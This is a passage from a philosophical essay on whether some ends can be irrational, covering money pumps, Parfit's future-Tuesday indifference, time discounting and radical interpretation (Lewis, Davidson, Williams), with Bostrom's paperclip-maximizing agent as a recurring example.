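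Gustafsson answers that if the agent doesn't prefer to follow its plan, it is hard to see what would be irrational about abandoning it. Thornley replies that the arguments about AI are meant to predict what advanced agents will do, not to establish what rationality requires. An agent can follow the rule because it prevents losses. This seems right, and the rule need not be one of the agent's ends. It settles a choice that the agent's preferences leave open, as tossing a coin would, so Gustafsson's objection to valuing plans for their own sake doesn't apply.

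Thornley contrasts his rule with one of Wentworth's, which is to trade only for something you strictly prefer to what you have. An agent following Wentworth's rule would refuse to swap the egg for the album even if it could then swap the album for the egg plus a dollar. Thornley's rule concerns only options already turned down, so by itself it doesn't prevent this mistake either. A better policy is to compare complete plans at the start, pick one such that no other plan has a result the agent prefers, and keep to it. If no chance events are involved, the agent will never prefer to deviate, because it could have planned for any result that is still available. The academic with cyclic preferences cannot follow this policy, because for every plan there is another whose result he prefers.

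Sami Petersen published a formal version of the defence of incomplete preferences in 2023. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite both Thornley and Petersen, and suggest building AI tools whose preferences are coherent within a limited task but do not fit any single utility function.

One critic of Thornley's post said its title was like claiming that no impossibility theorems about voting exist because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem might not hold. The critic also challenged Thornley to describe a powerful and useful system with incomplete preferences that didn't seem foolish. Thornley answered that people may call the theorems what they like, but none of them shows that an agent that fails to maximize expected utility will choose a dominated strategy in even one situation. He is right, but he goes too far in suggesting that money-pump arguments establish none of the other axioms without completeness.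 Gustafsson's arguments against cycles and for a weaker version of independence do not assume completeness, although his arguments for transitivity, continuity and the full version of independence do.

### A sign of inconsistency

Hardly anyone will meet a dean like Gustafsson's, and many philosophers think the loss of money is beside the point. Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, defends this view of Dutch books. Someone who is more confident that it will rain than that it will rain or snow would accept bets that guarantee a loss. Christensen holds that the loss is only a sign of a fault in her beliefs, and that someone with the same beliefs but no preferences would have the same fault. He therefore rejects Ramsey and Brian Skyrms's view that the fault is evaluating bets inconsistently.

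His objection to Ramsey and Skyrms does not carry over to money pumps, because money pumps are already about preferences. We can therefore read a pump as showing an inconsistency in how the agent evaluates its options, whether or not the agent cares about the fee. On this reading, even the agent that never gives up a paperclip for a colour would be incoherent.

The inconsistency is hard to identify, because the academic never both prefers one contract to another and fails to prefer it. Critics of transitivity such as Temkin may see nothing wrong with his preferences, and replying that he ought to have a single ranking assumes what the pump was supposed to prove. Christensen himself claims only that Dutch books give intuitive support to the laws of probability. The loss of $20 for nothing is more persuasive than the appeal to inconsistency, because it frustrates a preference the academic actually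 has. It gives the moderate Humean a reason to condemn the cycle without condemning any single preference in it, but only if the agent cares about what is lost.

Gustafsson combines the two readings. He agrees that it doesn't matter whether anyone will ever face the dean's offers. On his view, preferences are irrational if there is any possible situation in which they force an agent to pay for what the agent could have kept for free.

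### Which premises are about ends

The argument against cyclic preferences mostly requires that the agent have some end. The agent must have something to lose, be willing to give up a little of it to get what it prefers, and still care about it when the trading stops. An agent that wants paperclips can meet these conditions as easily as one that wants to save lives.

We need assumptions about particular ends when we try to extend the argument. To detect waste from behaviour alone, we have to assume that the agent wants a certain resource. To condemn every cycle among the academic's contracts, we have to say that nobody may value keeping to a plan or avoiding exploitation for its own sake. To defend continuity, we have to reject absolute priorities. None of these assumptions favours lives over paperclips, but the ban on caring about exploitation is a judgement about what an agent may want.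 Without that ban, an academic who wanted above all not to be exploited could refuse all the dean's offers and keep his original contract without paying anything.

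## Future-Tuesday indifference and coherent ends that seem irrational

Even if the axioms allow any end, some coherent ends might still be irrational. The moderate Humean denies this. The most famous counterexample to her view comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which describes a hedonist who cares greatly and equally about all his future pains and pleasures, except those on future Tuesdays, which he doesn't care about at all. He would rather have a very painful operation next Tuesday than a much milder one next Wednesday. He has no false beliefs. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will feel it, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar.

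### The hedonist's utility function

We can write the hedonist's utility as a weighted sum of his daily experiences:

U = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ.

Here hᵢ measures how pleasant or painful day i is, with pains as negative numbers. The weight wᵢ is 0 if day i is a Tuesday and 1 otherwise. Suppose agony is −100, a mild pain is −1, and nothing else happens to him. Agony on Tuesday has a utility of 0 × (−100) = 0 and a mild pain on Wednesday has 1 × (−1) = −1, so he chooses the agony. He would even choose certain agony on Tuesday over a 1 per cent chance of the mild pain on Wednesday, because that chance has an expected utility of −0.01.

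Anyone who ranks lotteries by the expected value of such a sum satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The example therefore can't show that the axioms forbid an end, and it works only if the hedonist is coherent. It is a problem for the moderate Humean because she thinks rationality requires only coherence.

She might reply that he is coherent at each moment but not over time. Parfit's hedonist ignores only future Tuesdays, but cares about his pain in the normal way when Tuesday comes. We should therefore distinguish this wavering hedonist from a steady one, who gives Tuesdays no weight even on Tuesdays.

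### Paying to move a pain and paying to move it back

Suppose the wavering hedonist needs an operation. It would cause 10 units of pain on Wednesday, but 50 on Tuesday evening, when a clumsier surgeon is on duty. He has an appointment for Wednesday, the clinic charges $5 to change the date, and he minds losing a dollar as much as one unit of pain.

| When he decides | Value of operation on Tuesday | Value of operation on Wednesday | What he does |
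|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | −10 | Pays $5 to move it to Tuesday |
| Tuesday morning | −50 | −10 | Pays $5 to move it back to Wednesday |

He ends up with his original appointment and is $10 poorer. If he foresees this on Monday, he will not pay for an appointment he is going to cancel, but he would pay up to $10 for one he can't cancel. On Tuesday he would then pay up to $40 to get out of it. Richard Chappell's blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports that the philosopher Sharon Street described the successive stages of such a man as at war with each other.

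Nobody can exploit the steady hedonist in this way. He ranks his options every day by the same total, U minus the dollars he has paid, so once he has moved the operation to Tuesday, he leaves it there. Because each trade he accepts raises that total, no series of trades can return him to his original appointment with less money.

Podgorski's *Rationality and Time Bias* (2025) gives a similar example. Garfield hates pain on Mondays, and would rather have an operation without anaesthetic on a Tuesday than with anaesthetic on a Monday. He feels the same about the past. If he learned of a childhood accident that had hurt him but that he had forgotten, he would be glad to hear that it happened on a Tuesday and not a Monday. He ranks a pain the same way no matter when he considers it, so he too is safe from exploitation.

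The wavering hedonist is exploitable because his preferences change, not because they concern Tuesdays. Someone who prefers apples to oranges on Monday and the reverse on Tuesday might also pay for a swap and then pay to undo it. Yet people often change what they want without seeming irrational, as when a new parent starts to care less about a career. Brian Hedden, whose view Podgorski discusses, holds that rationality concerns only a person's attitudes at a single time. If he is right, the wavering hedonist's change of mind is not irrational.

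### Steady and unsteady discounting

Economists study a similar contrast in a much more common attitude, the preference for having pleasures sooner and pains later. Someone who discounts exponentially reduces the value of a pleasure by the same proportion for each day of delay, whereas someone who discounts hyperbolically reduces it by a large proportion for the first day and by smaller proportions after that.

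Suppose two people can each have 6 units of pleasure on Tuesday or 10 on Wednesday. One discounts exponentially and multiplies a pleasure's value by 2/3 for each day of delay. The other discounts hyperbolically and divides the value of a pleasure t days away by 1 + t, which gives the discounts in one of Podgorski's examples.

| | 6 units on Tuesday | 10 units on Wednesday | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
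| Exponential, on Monday | 4 | 4.44 | Wait |
| Exponential, on Tuesday | 6 | 6.67 | Wait |
| Hyperbolic, on Monday | 3 | 3.33 | Wait |
| Hyperbolic, on Tuesday | 6 | 5 | Don't wait |

The hyperbolic discounter would pay a small fee on Monday to swap the 6 units for the 10, and another fee on Tuesday to swap back.

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956), the economist Strotz argued that only exponential discounting avoids such reversals. People who foresee a reversal can commit themselves in advance, as the wavering hedonist does when he pays for an appointment he can't cancel. If they can't, Strotz argued, they should choose the best of the plans they will actually carry out.

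Strotz's result assumes that people discount a given delay the same way on every date, which Podgorski calls Stationarity. If the hyperbolic discounter became more patient on Tuesday, and discounted Wednesday's pleasure by only a third, she would still want to wait and nobody could exploit her. Arif Ahmed defends Stationarity as a requirement of rationality by asking why a person's patience should depend on how long she has lived. Podgorski replies that a pattern of preferences can be permissible even if there is no reason to have it rather than another.

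Being safe from exploitation is poor evidence of good sense. Someone who halves the weight she gives a pain for each day of delay is an exponential discounter, and her discounting doesn't expose her to exploitation. Yet she would choose 1,000 units of pain in ten days over 1 unit today, because 1,000/2¹⁰ is about 0.98. That seems almost as foolish as choosing agony on a Tuesday. Real people's discounting seems to be closer to hyperbolic, which can be exploited. So the exploitation argument counts against a common human tendency but not against the steady hedonist, and anyone who thinks him irrational needs a different argument.

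### Parfit's charge of arbitrariness

Parfit argued that the hedonist prefers the worse of two pains for no reason. The agony will happen on a Tuesday, but that does not make it less bad.

Parfit compared the man with Future-Tuesday indifference with two other imaginary people. One cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about anything later, so he would choose three weeks of pain in thirteen months over two weeks of pain in eleven. The other gives generously to the victims of a flood within a mile of his home, but nothing to people a quarter of a mile further away. Parfit wrote that in each case the concern depends on a property that is "purely positional, and which draws an arbitrary line".

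Parfit didn't object to strange tastes. He thought neither loving nor hating cold showers could be irrational. He also quoted Thomas Nagel's example of someone who wants there to be parsley on the moon, and called this desire an excellent whim. He thought the charge of irrationality was most plausible when people discriminate between equally bad pains or equally good pleasures.

A Humean could answer that nobody who knew the facts and thought clearly would be indifferent to their own pain on future Tuesdays. Parfit replied that this claim might be false, and that if the Humean makes it true by definition, she has already decided which desires are irrational. Even if the claim is true, a theory of rationality should explain what would be wrong with such a desire.

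Podgorski states the argument more formally. A rational person does not base preferences on differences that provide no reason to prefer one thing to another. The day of the week is such a difference, so it is irrational to care about it. Preferring chocolate ice cream to vanilla can still be rational, because enjoying the taste more is a reason to prefer it.

A Humean can reject the principle by denying that there are any reasons for wanting things for their own sake. A less radical critic can accept such reasons but say that we may also want things for no reason. Others hold that desires create reasons. If it is good for people to get what they want, Garfield's wish to avoid pain on Mondays makes it better for him to suffer on a Tuesday, and so gives him a reason to prefer it. Podgorski concludes that the argument succeeds only if all these views are wrong, and many philosophers hold at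 least one of them.

Harming himself does not necessarily make the hedonist irrational, because rationality does not seem to require people to put their own good first. Someone who makes sacrifices for others can be perfectly rational. If we require only that people care about their own good to some extent, they can also care about the day of the week. To rule that out, we would have to return to the claim that the day is an arbitrary thing to care about.

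### Is arbitrariness a kind of incoherence?

If treating similar pains differently were incoherent, the moderate Humean could condemn the hedonist too, and he would not be a counterexample to her view. *Examples of Irrational Desires* (2007), another post on Chappell's blog, argues that the hedonist fails to treat like cases alike, and that a more coherent set of desires would count Tuesdays like other days. Meghan Sullivan similarly regards the ban on arbitrary preferences as a basic requirement of consistency.

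Podgorski thinks this is a mistake, because preferences can lack reasons without conflicting with each other. He seems right, at least about coherence in decision theory's sense. The hedonist regards a pain on Tuesday as different from a pain on Wednesday. To show that he shouldn't, we need a judgement about which differences matter, just as Broome needed one for his requirements of indifference. A mother who cares more about her own child's pain than about a stranger's also distinguishes between pains that feel the same. If we think that she is right to do so and the hedonist isn't, it is because we think that being someone's mother matters in a way that the day of the week doesn't.

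We might avoid this judgement by comparing ends with scientific theories. A theory with an unexplained exception for Tuesdays is worse than one without it, and perhaps the same is true of a set of ends. But if simplicity makes ends more rational, an agent that wants only paperclips has more rational ends than nearly every human.

Parfit's own argument depends on a similar judgement. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, points out that Parfit gives pain a rational importance that he would not give to, say, the smell of eucalyptus, without offering an argument for doing so. Adams thinks Parfit is relying on intuition. This is no reason to reject Parfit's view of pain, which almost everyone shares, but it means he cannot show by logic alone that the hedonist is irrational.

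### Street's defence and the experience machine

Street defended the hedonist in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* explains her theory, on which all facts about a person's reasons follow from that person's own judgements about what counts in favour of what. People can still make mistakes about their reasons. Someone who judges that she must get to Rome at once has a reason to take a plane, even if she doesn't realize that only flying will get her there in time. But if a person's judgements are fully coherent and she knows the relevant facts, there is no further standard by which she could be wrong.

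This seems to imply that a perfectly coherent Caligula who judged that he had reason to torture people for fun would have one. The steady hedonist is a less alarming example of what Street calls an ideally coherent eccentric. Street accepts that he has no reason to avoid agony on Tuesdays, and argues that this seems less absurd once we imagine him in detail.

As Chappell describes her example, a man called Indy goes through regular psychological cycles, perhaps because of some strange evolutionary history. On Tuesdays he feels detached from pain, like a Buddhist monk who stays calm while burning coals touch his skin. He has the sensation but doesn't suffer from it in the ordinary way, so it seems quite sensible for him to schedule his operations for Tuesdays.

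Chappell objects that Indy is responding to a difference in how the pain feels. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he might notice that he no longer minded his pain and infer that it was Tuesday. Parfit's example requires someone whose pains feel the same every day and who ignores some of them only because of the date. If such a man mistook a Tuesday for a Wednesday, his pain would feel as terrible as on any other day.

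To separate the two men, Chappell offers a choice involving an experience machine, which can produce any experience:

1. On Tuesday, the machine will make him suffer intensely. It may also convince him that it is Wednesday, so that he can't detach himself from the pain.
2. On Wednesday, the machine will make him suffer moderately.

If Indy chooses the moderate suffering, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays and had only been able to avoid it. If he chooses the intense suffering, he no longer seems sensible. Chappell concludes that genuine indifference to suffering on Tuesdays is as irrational as it first appeared.

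This is a good objection to Street's attempt to make the hedonist seem reasonable. It does not refute her theory, because she could accept that a man who chooses the intense suffering has the reasons that his judgements imply. He remains coherent even while the machine is running. He wants the pain to stop because he thinks it is Wednesday, and if he learned the date he would again think that the pain didn't matter. But most of us find it very hard to believe that such a man has no reason to avoid intense suffering, and this counts against Street's theory.

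### Whether future agony gives reasons now

Street's theory is a form of subjectivism, the view that our reasons depend on what we care about. Parfit argues in *On What Matters* (2011) that subjectivists cannot explain why everyone has a reason to avoid future agony, since a person might not care about it now.

Shemmer (2019), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, gives the more ordinary example of a young hiker who jumps from rock to rock along a cliff without a rope. He knows that a fall could leave him in terrible pain and disabled for life, but he doesn't care. Many subjectivists conclude that he has no reason to be careful, because they think only present desires provide reasons.

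David Sobel, another subjectivist, disagrees. He holds that if you will later have a reason to get something, you have a reason now to help bring that about. Agony is by definition a state that people want to escape, so the hiker will have a reason to escape it when it comes, and so has a reason today to avoid it. On this view, the wavering hedonist has a reason on Monday not to move his operation, because on Tuesday he will want to escape the pain. Sobel's principle applies equally to any end, including that of someone who will want paperclips next week.

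Shemmer argues that the principle needs a defence that Sobel has not given. Sobel says that following it serves a person's concerns, but the dispute is about whether future concerns should count now. The principle also has odd results. If you will one day lose all your intellectual interests and want only to get rich, it requires you to start working towards that fortune now, even if a life of making money doesn't appeal to you at all.

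Shemmer answers that future reasons sometimes count in the present. People often misjudge what they really care about, so they can have good reason to adopt stable policies towards the future instead of following whatever they seem to want at the moment. How stable these policies should be varies from person to person. This gives the hiker a reason to be careful if his recklessness does not reflect his deeper concerns. The argument is weaker against Parfit's hedonist if he understands himself perfectly and really doesn't care about Tuesdays.

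Sobel's definition of agony also raises a difficulty for the steady hedonist. If being in agony involves wanting it to stop, he must want his agony on Tuesday to stop, even if he thinks the pain doesn't matter. But Parfit distinguishes disliking a sensation from having a preference about when to feel it. The steady hedonist can therefore dislike the pain as he feels it and still stand by his decision to have it on a Tuesday, much as a dieter can crave cake and still be glad there is none in the house. Sobel could then say that the dislike gives the hedonist a reason, while Street could say that his considered judgement overrides it.

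### Preferences about past and future pain

The claim that a pain's date is irrelevant has the awkward consequence that it is irrational to prefer a pain to be in the past. Parfit imagined waking up in hospital, unable to remember whether he had a ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation later today. Both are extremely painful. Most people would rather have had the ten-hour operation, although it involves far more pain.

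Dougherty (2015), in *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, accepts that conclusion. He imagines Victoria, who values past pains and pleasures at a fifth of what they were worth to her when they were in the future. On Friday she chooses between an hour of sunbathing, worth 10 to her, and an hour of mowing the lawn, worth −10 but leaving her with a tidy lawn worth 15. She prefers sunbathing, by 10 to 5. By Saturday evening the sunbathing counts for only 2, while mowing would have counted for 15 − 2 = 13. She now wishes she had mowed the lawn, although she has learned nothing new about either activity. Dougherty's complaint, like the exploitation argument, is about a change in preferences, so it does not apply to the steady hedonist, whose preferences never change.

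Phillips (2021), in *Why Future-Bias Isn't Rationally Evaluable*, argues that a preference for past over future pain is neither rational nor irrational. On her view, we can assess a preference only if we can imagine both alternatives, including whatever makes one seem better. When the alternatives are pains or pleasures, we must be able to imagine them from the inside. She argues that preferences for past over future pain fail this condition.

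Phillips's argument helps Parfit more than it helps the hedonist. It removes an apparent double standard by letting us call it irrational to prefer a greater pain merely because it is further in the future, without having to explain why it is rational to prefer a greater pain in the past. The hedonist can also imagine his alternatives without obvious difficulty, for example by picturing a painful operation with a calendar on the wall showing Tuesday. A Humean may still say that no single preference is rational or irrational, but she has to support that with her general theory of desire rather than with Phillips's argument.

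### Irrational or merely mistaken

Some of this disagreement is about the word "irrational". In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit used it to mean "open to rational criticism", which is a matter of degree. Parfit (2001) later distinguished what people have reason to do, which depends on the facts, from what is rational for them to do, which depends on their beliefs. If you falsely believe that your hotel is on fire, it may be rational to jump into the canal, although you have no reason to. He thought the two coincide for someone who knows the relevant facts. The hedonist knows all about his operations, so on this view he is irrational if he has no reason to prefer the agony.

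T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), used "irrational" more narrowly, for people whose attitudes conflict with their own judgements. A hedonist who judges that pain on Tuesdays matters as much as any other pain, but can't bring himself to care about it, is irrational in this sense. One who sincerely judges that it doesn't matter is only mistaken about what matters. In Fogal and Worsnip's terms, this second hedonist is structurally rational, because his attitudes fit together, but he may be substantively irrational, because he may be failing to respond to a reason.

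Whether we call the hedonist "irrational" matters less than it seems. On Scanlon's definition, the moderate Humean may be right that the hedonist is not irrational. But this gives little support to Hume's view that no desire can be mistaken, because the definition allows that the hedonist has a strong reason to avoid the agony and is ignoring it. Parfit similarly wrote in 1984 that if Hume's followers agree that some desires provide no good reason for acting, their refusal to call those desires irrational is a trivial difference.

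### From Tuesdays to paperclips

Even if Parfit is right about the hedonist, his argument does not obviously apply to an agent that wants only paperclips. The hedonist distinguishes between equally bad pains, but a paperclip maker that counts every paperclip equally, whatever day it was made, makes no such distinction.

To call an agent irrational for letting a hundred people die to make one more paperclip, Parfit would need his other claim, that it is irrational to want something that is in no respect worth wanting. But he thought that few actual desires were irrational in this way. He also allowed that someone with no concern for others, though deplorable, may not be irrational, and he left open whether reason requires us to care about other people's needs. So his 1984 view does not clearly imply that the agent is irrational.

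The hedonist's choice seems irrational largely because he will suffer for it himself. A paperclip maker might never feel pain or regret its choice, so calling its end irrational requires a more controversial claim about what is worth wanting.

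## Radical interpretation and whether an agent can have just any end

The relabelling proof swaps the ends of an agent that already has preferences, but some philosophers doubt that the result is always a possible agent. They hold that a creature wants something only if the best interpretation of the creature includes that desire, and that on the best interpretation the creature is mostly sensible.

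### Interpreting Karl

Donald Davidson and David Lewis developed this idea in the 1970s. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), Lewis imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, and what his particles do and would do in other circumstances. We have to work out from these facts what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Lewis was asking how the physical facts make it true that Karl wants one thing and not another, not how to get to know people in practice.

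Lewis looked for the answer in common sense. We all have a rough theory of how people's beliefs and desires relate to what they perceive and do, and Lewis thought that having beliefs and desires is a matter of more or less fitting that theory. It includes two principles that matter here:

- Rationalization: Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, he should have beliefs and desires that make raising it a good idea.
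- Charity: Karl should believe what he ought to believe and want what he ought to want, in our opinion.

Lewis used decision theory to make the first principle precise. Of all the things Karl could do at a given moment, the one he does should have the highest expected utility, given his own beliefs and desires. Lewis regarded decision theory as "the very core of our common-sense theory of persons", so he didn't think that using it brought specialized science into common sense.

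Davidson, who gave the project its name, allowed the interpreter to use only facts about behaviour. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson explain his method in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*. The interpreter observes which of two sentences a person would rather have true, without knowing what either sentence means. Patterns in these preferences show which expression means "not both", and the interpreter can use that expression to define "and", "or" and "not". The interpreter then uses Jeffrey's decision theory to work out the person's degrees of belief, and so which sentences the person holds true. Finally, the interpreter looks for meanings that make as many of those sentences true as possible.

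### The saucer of mud

Elliott, in *Radical Misinterpretation*, pieces together Lewis's later theory from two decades of his papers and letters. In it, Lewis divides his constraints into two kinds, of which the principles of fit are the more important. Under these principles, a state is an intention to raise one's hand only if it typically makes the hand go up, and an experience of something round only if round things typically cause it. Beliefs and desires must also fit what the agent would do if it had different evidence. For example, Karl can be afraid of clowns even if he never meets one, because he would run away if he saw a red nose.

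The other kind, the principles of humanity, limits which beliefs and desires we may ascribe to someone. Lewis allowed that tastes differ, but thought "a bedrock craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible".

The saucer of mud comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). Suppose a man says he wants one. He has no use for it and doesn't enjoy the smell or feel of mud; he just wants it. Anscombe thought we could not make sense of this as wanting. *On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) quotes two conditions from her book: a person must see what he wants "under the aspect of some good", and this must "really be one of the many forms of good". He may be wrong about whether the thing has that good. If he says mud will soothe his sunburn, we understand him even if it won't.

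Anscombe's conditions are stricter than Lewis's. She thought nobody could want something without seeing some good in it, whereas Lewis only presumed that people don't have very strange desires, and other evidence can outweigh that presumption.

### Paperclips or staples?

The principles of fit alone can't determine what an agent believes and wants. Suppose a machine has two levers and always pulls the left one, which usually makes a paperclip. We naturally suppose that it wants paperclips, and that it thinks the left lever will make one with probability 0.9 and the right lever with probability 0.2. But we could also suppose that it wants staples, and that it assigns those same probabilities to each lever making a staple. On both readings, the left lever has an expected utility of 0.9 and the right lever 0.2, so both explain why the machine pulls the left lever.

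More tests may not help. If we rewire the levers so that the left one makes staples, the machine looks at the results and switches to the right lever. We would expect this if it wants paperclips, but also if it wants staples and is convinced that whatever looks like a staple is really a paperclip and whatever looks like a paperclip is really a staple. The staple reading swaps the two objects in both the machine's beliefs and its desires, so the swaps cancel out and the expected behavior is the same.

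To reject the staple reading, we have to say that the beliefs it ascribes to the machine are foolish, because seeing a staple is excellent evidence that there is a staple. This judgment relies on a principle of humanity, which here supports the conclusion that the machine wants paperclips. Being charitable about an agent's beliefs can therefore lead us to ascribe a strange end to it.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson summarize the philosopher Robert Williams's "bubble" interpretation, which also fits all of an agent's behaviour. On this interpretation, the agent thinks it very unlikely that anything happens beyond its immediate surroundings, and wouldn't care if it did. Suppose a woman posts a cheque to help famine victims on another continent. The bubble interpretation is that she wants the cheque to be in the letterbox and doesn't care what happens to it afterwards. If she later flies out to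 visit the victims, we can make the bubble big enough to include every place she will ever see. A machine that seems to want paperclips throughout the universe might similarly care only about those it will one day detect.

### A lover of paperclips or an incompetent hater

These readings all assume that the agent acts sensibly on its beliefs and desires. Without that assumption, behaviour reveals even less. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study how an AI system could work out what people want by watching them. They model a person as a reward function R, which gives a value to each action in each state, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy π. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. The AI is given the full policy and must find a planner and reward function for which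 p(R) = π.

The trouble is that every reward function fits every policy. One planner ignores the reward and always produces π, so p(R) = π whatever R is. There are also less trivial examples. Let R give 1 to the action that π takes in each state and 0 to every other action, as in Shah's construction. A greedy planner, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward, then produces π. But if we reverse the sign of every reward, the action that had the highest reward now has the lowest. An anti-greedy planner, which picks the lowest reward, therefore also produces π. A machine that always makes paperclips could be any of the following:

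| Reading | Reward for making a paperclip | Reward for not making one | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent lover of paperclips | 1 | 0 | Picks the highest reward |
| Incompetent hater of paperclips | −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest reward |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Ignores the rewards |

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the simplest reading need not be the right one. They measure a reading's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any reading that fits the policy must contain enough information to produce it, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the policy. Readings like those in the table add very little to that description, so they are about as short as possible. A realistic account of a person's goals and biases would probably be longer. It would also have an opposite of about the same length, because reversing the signs of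 the planner and the reward takes hardly any code. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, since the length of a program depends on the programming language.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need some "normative assumptions" about rewards or planners that we can't get from observation. Lewis's principle of rationalization is such an assumption. It excludes the incompetent hater, because someone who always does what he least wants to do has no good reason for anything he does.

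Lewis also let the interpreter look inside the agent. Suppose the machine's program scores each action, giving lower scores to actions that would make more paperclips, and picks the action with the lowest score. A programmer would call this score a cost and say that the program is trying to make paperclips. It would be perverse to call it a reward and say that the program is trying to avoid making paperclips. So the result is a strong objection to inferring ends from behaviour alone, but a weaker one to Lewis's project.

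### The trilemma

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that Lewis's or Davidson's project can succeed, even with the help of decision theory. They think either project's best hope is a representation theorem that gives each agent only one set of probabilities and utilities, which would rule out rival interpretations. They argue that every existing theorem has at least one of three faults.

**Underdetermination.** In Jeffrey's theory, the same preferences fit different probabilities. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson imagine a woman called Karla and two propositions: that she will have a successful career and it will snow in London, and that she will have a successful career and it will snow in Copenhagen. Suppose the London proposition has a probability of 0.20 and a desirability of 0.9, and the Copenhagen proposition has a probability of 0.25 and a desirability of 0.2. By trading probability against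 desirability, as we did for Mr Smith, we can change the probabilities to 0.29 and 0.275 without changing any of Karla's preferences. The London proposition is now the more likely of the two, so her preferences don't determine which she thinks more likely. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson suggest that this can happen with almost any two propositions that matter to her, but that claim is too strong. If she finds the two equally desirable, the trade multiplies both probabilities by the same number, and their order stays the same.

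**Inapplicability.** Savage's theorem determines an agent's probabilities uniquely, but only if the agent ranks impossible acts, called constant acts, that have the same consequence in every state of the world. Gaifman and Liu reduced the number of constant acts needed to two, but each must still have the same consequence whether a meteorite soon kills everyone or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think it implausible that people must rank such acts to have any beliefs or desires.

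Other theorems rely on facts that the interpreter can't discover. James Joyce's theorem takes as given which propositions a person is more confident of, but this is part of what the interpreter is trying to find out. Richard Bradley's theorem requires preferences between conditionals, such as "if we have chicken, there will be white wine" and "if we have beef, there will be beer". We can offer Karla chicken with white wine or beef with beer, but we can't offer her a choice between the two conditionals.

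These faults matter less for ends than for beliefs, because Karla's preferences about what is true are the same under every interpretation that Jeffrey's theory allows.

Elliott replies that Lewis never relied on such a theorem. Lewis thought that a person's beliefs and desires depend not only on their preferences but also on what they have perceived, how they would respond to other evidence, and which beliefs are reasonable. He also didn't think that we can read preferences directly from choices. In one of Elliott's examples, Karl is cycling towards someone on the wrong side of the path. His first choice is to change lanes, his second is to carry on and let the other cyclist go around him, and his last is to stop. To test whether he prefers carrying on to stopping, we could make it impossible for him to change lanes. But he might then conclude that the other cyclist can't change lanes either,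 and stop.

Elliott also points out that Lewis wanted an interpretation that makes a person modestly rational, although many believe he wanted the one that makes a person as rational as possible. Lewis knew that ordinary people fall well short of ideal rationality, and wrote that common sense "credits us with a modicum of rationality in our acting, believing, and desiring". An interpretation that makes Karl too rational would therefore be wrong. If agents only have to be near enough to rational, a single strange end might not disqualify an otherwise sensible agent.

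Elliott shows that Lewis had more means of ruling out interpretations than his critics thought, but not that these always leave only one. Lewis expected some cases to be indeterminate because no interpretation fits all the principles perfectly. He refused to believe that two very different interpretations could both fit them perfectly, and said that a proof of this would only convince him that we had not yet found all the principles.

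### Williams's appeal to good reasons

*The Metaphysics of Representation* (Williams 2021), a summary of a 2020 book of the same name, gives charity a bigger role than Lewis did. On this theory, the correct interpretation of an agent is the one that makes the agent most rational, and being rational includes responding well to reasons.

Williams begins with perception and movement. The metal strip in a thermostat represents the temperature of the room because its function is to bend as the temperature changes, and Williams thinks that our perceptual states represent things in roughly the same way. We can use this account to work out what evidence an agent has and which movements it intends to make. To find out what it believes and wants, we look for the beliefs that its evidence best justifies, together with desires that make sense of its actions.

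Pautz (2021) illustrates the theory with Sally, a prehistoric woman with no language who sees a ripe tomato and picks it. We could interpret her as believing that it is a chunk of mud and wanting to eat mud. Her action would then make sense given her beliefs and desires, so she would be structurally rational. But she has good reason to think that it is a tomato and no good reason to want to eat mud, so she is more rational on the ordinary interpretation. Williams rules out the bubble interpretation in the same way, since someone with normal evidence would be unreasonable to think that the world ends just beyond what she can see.

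Like Broome's principle of individuation, Williams's theory requires us to judge which desires are reasonable. Pautz's review, *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams*, notes that Williams says much less about this than about reasonable beliefs. Suppose someone throws a rock at Sally and she moves out of the way. On a perverse interpretation, she wants the rock to hit her and believes that moving away will magically make it do so. Williams needs to explain why it would be unreasonable for her to want severe pain. Pautz suggests that the experience of pain gives her a reason to avoid it. But this would not help to show that a paperclip maker's end is unreasonable if the paperclip maker is a machine without feelings, because it would have no experiences to give it reasons for wanting anything else.

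Chalmers, in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, argues that Williams doesn't need reasonable ends to solve the bubble puzzle. Suppose Sally can perceive things up to 100 metres away. If perception gives her the concept of being a metre apart, she can think about something 200 metres away by adding metres together. Williams (2021), in *Reply to Critics*, answers that her perceptual states might instead represent a contrived relation that matches distance inside the bubble and differs from it outside. Chalmers's solution needs a way to rule out this relation, and Williams doubts that the functions of perceptual states can provide one.

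Chalmers also objects that we can easily imagine people with no morals at all, and interpret them when we meet them, because their beliefs and desires can still fit together. It is much harder to imagine someone who rejects the simplest logical inferences or who systematically chooses means that defeat their own ends. Chalmers takes this as evidence that logic and means-end reasoning matter much more to being an agent than having good ends does. Bostrom's paperclip maker seems easy to interpret too, since people who read about it readily understand why it would want more steel.

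### Could anything want only paperclips?

Charity makes paperclips one of the last ends we should ascribe to an agent, but Lewis's version still allows an agent to want only paperclips. His principles of humanity mainly help us choose between interpretations that fit equally well.

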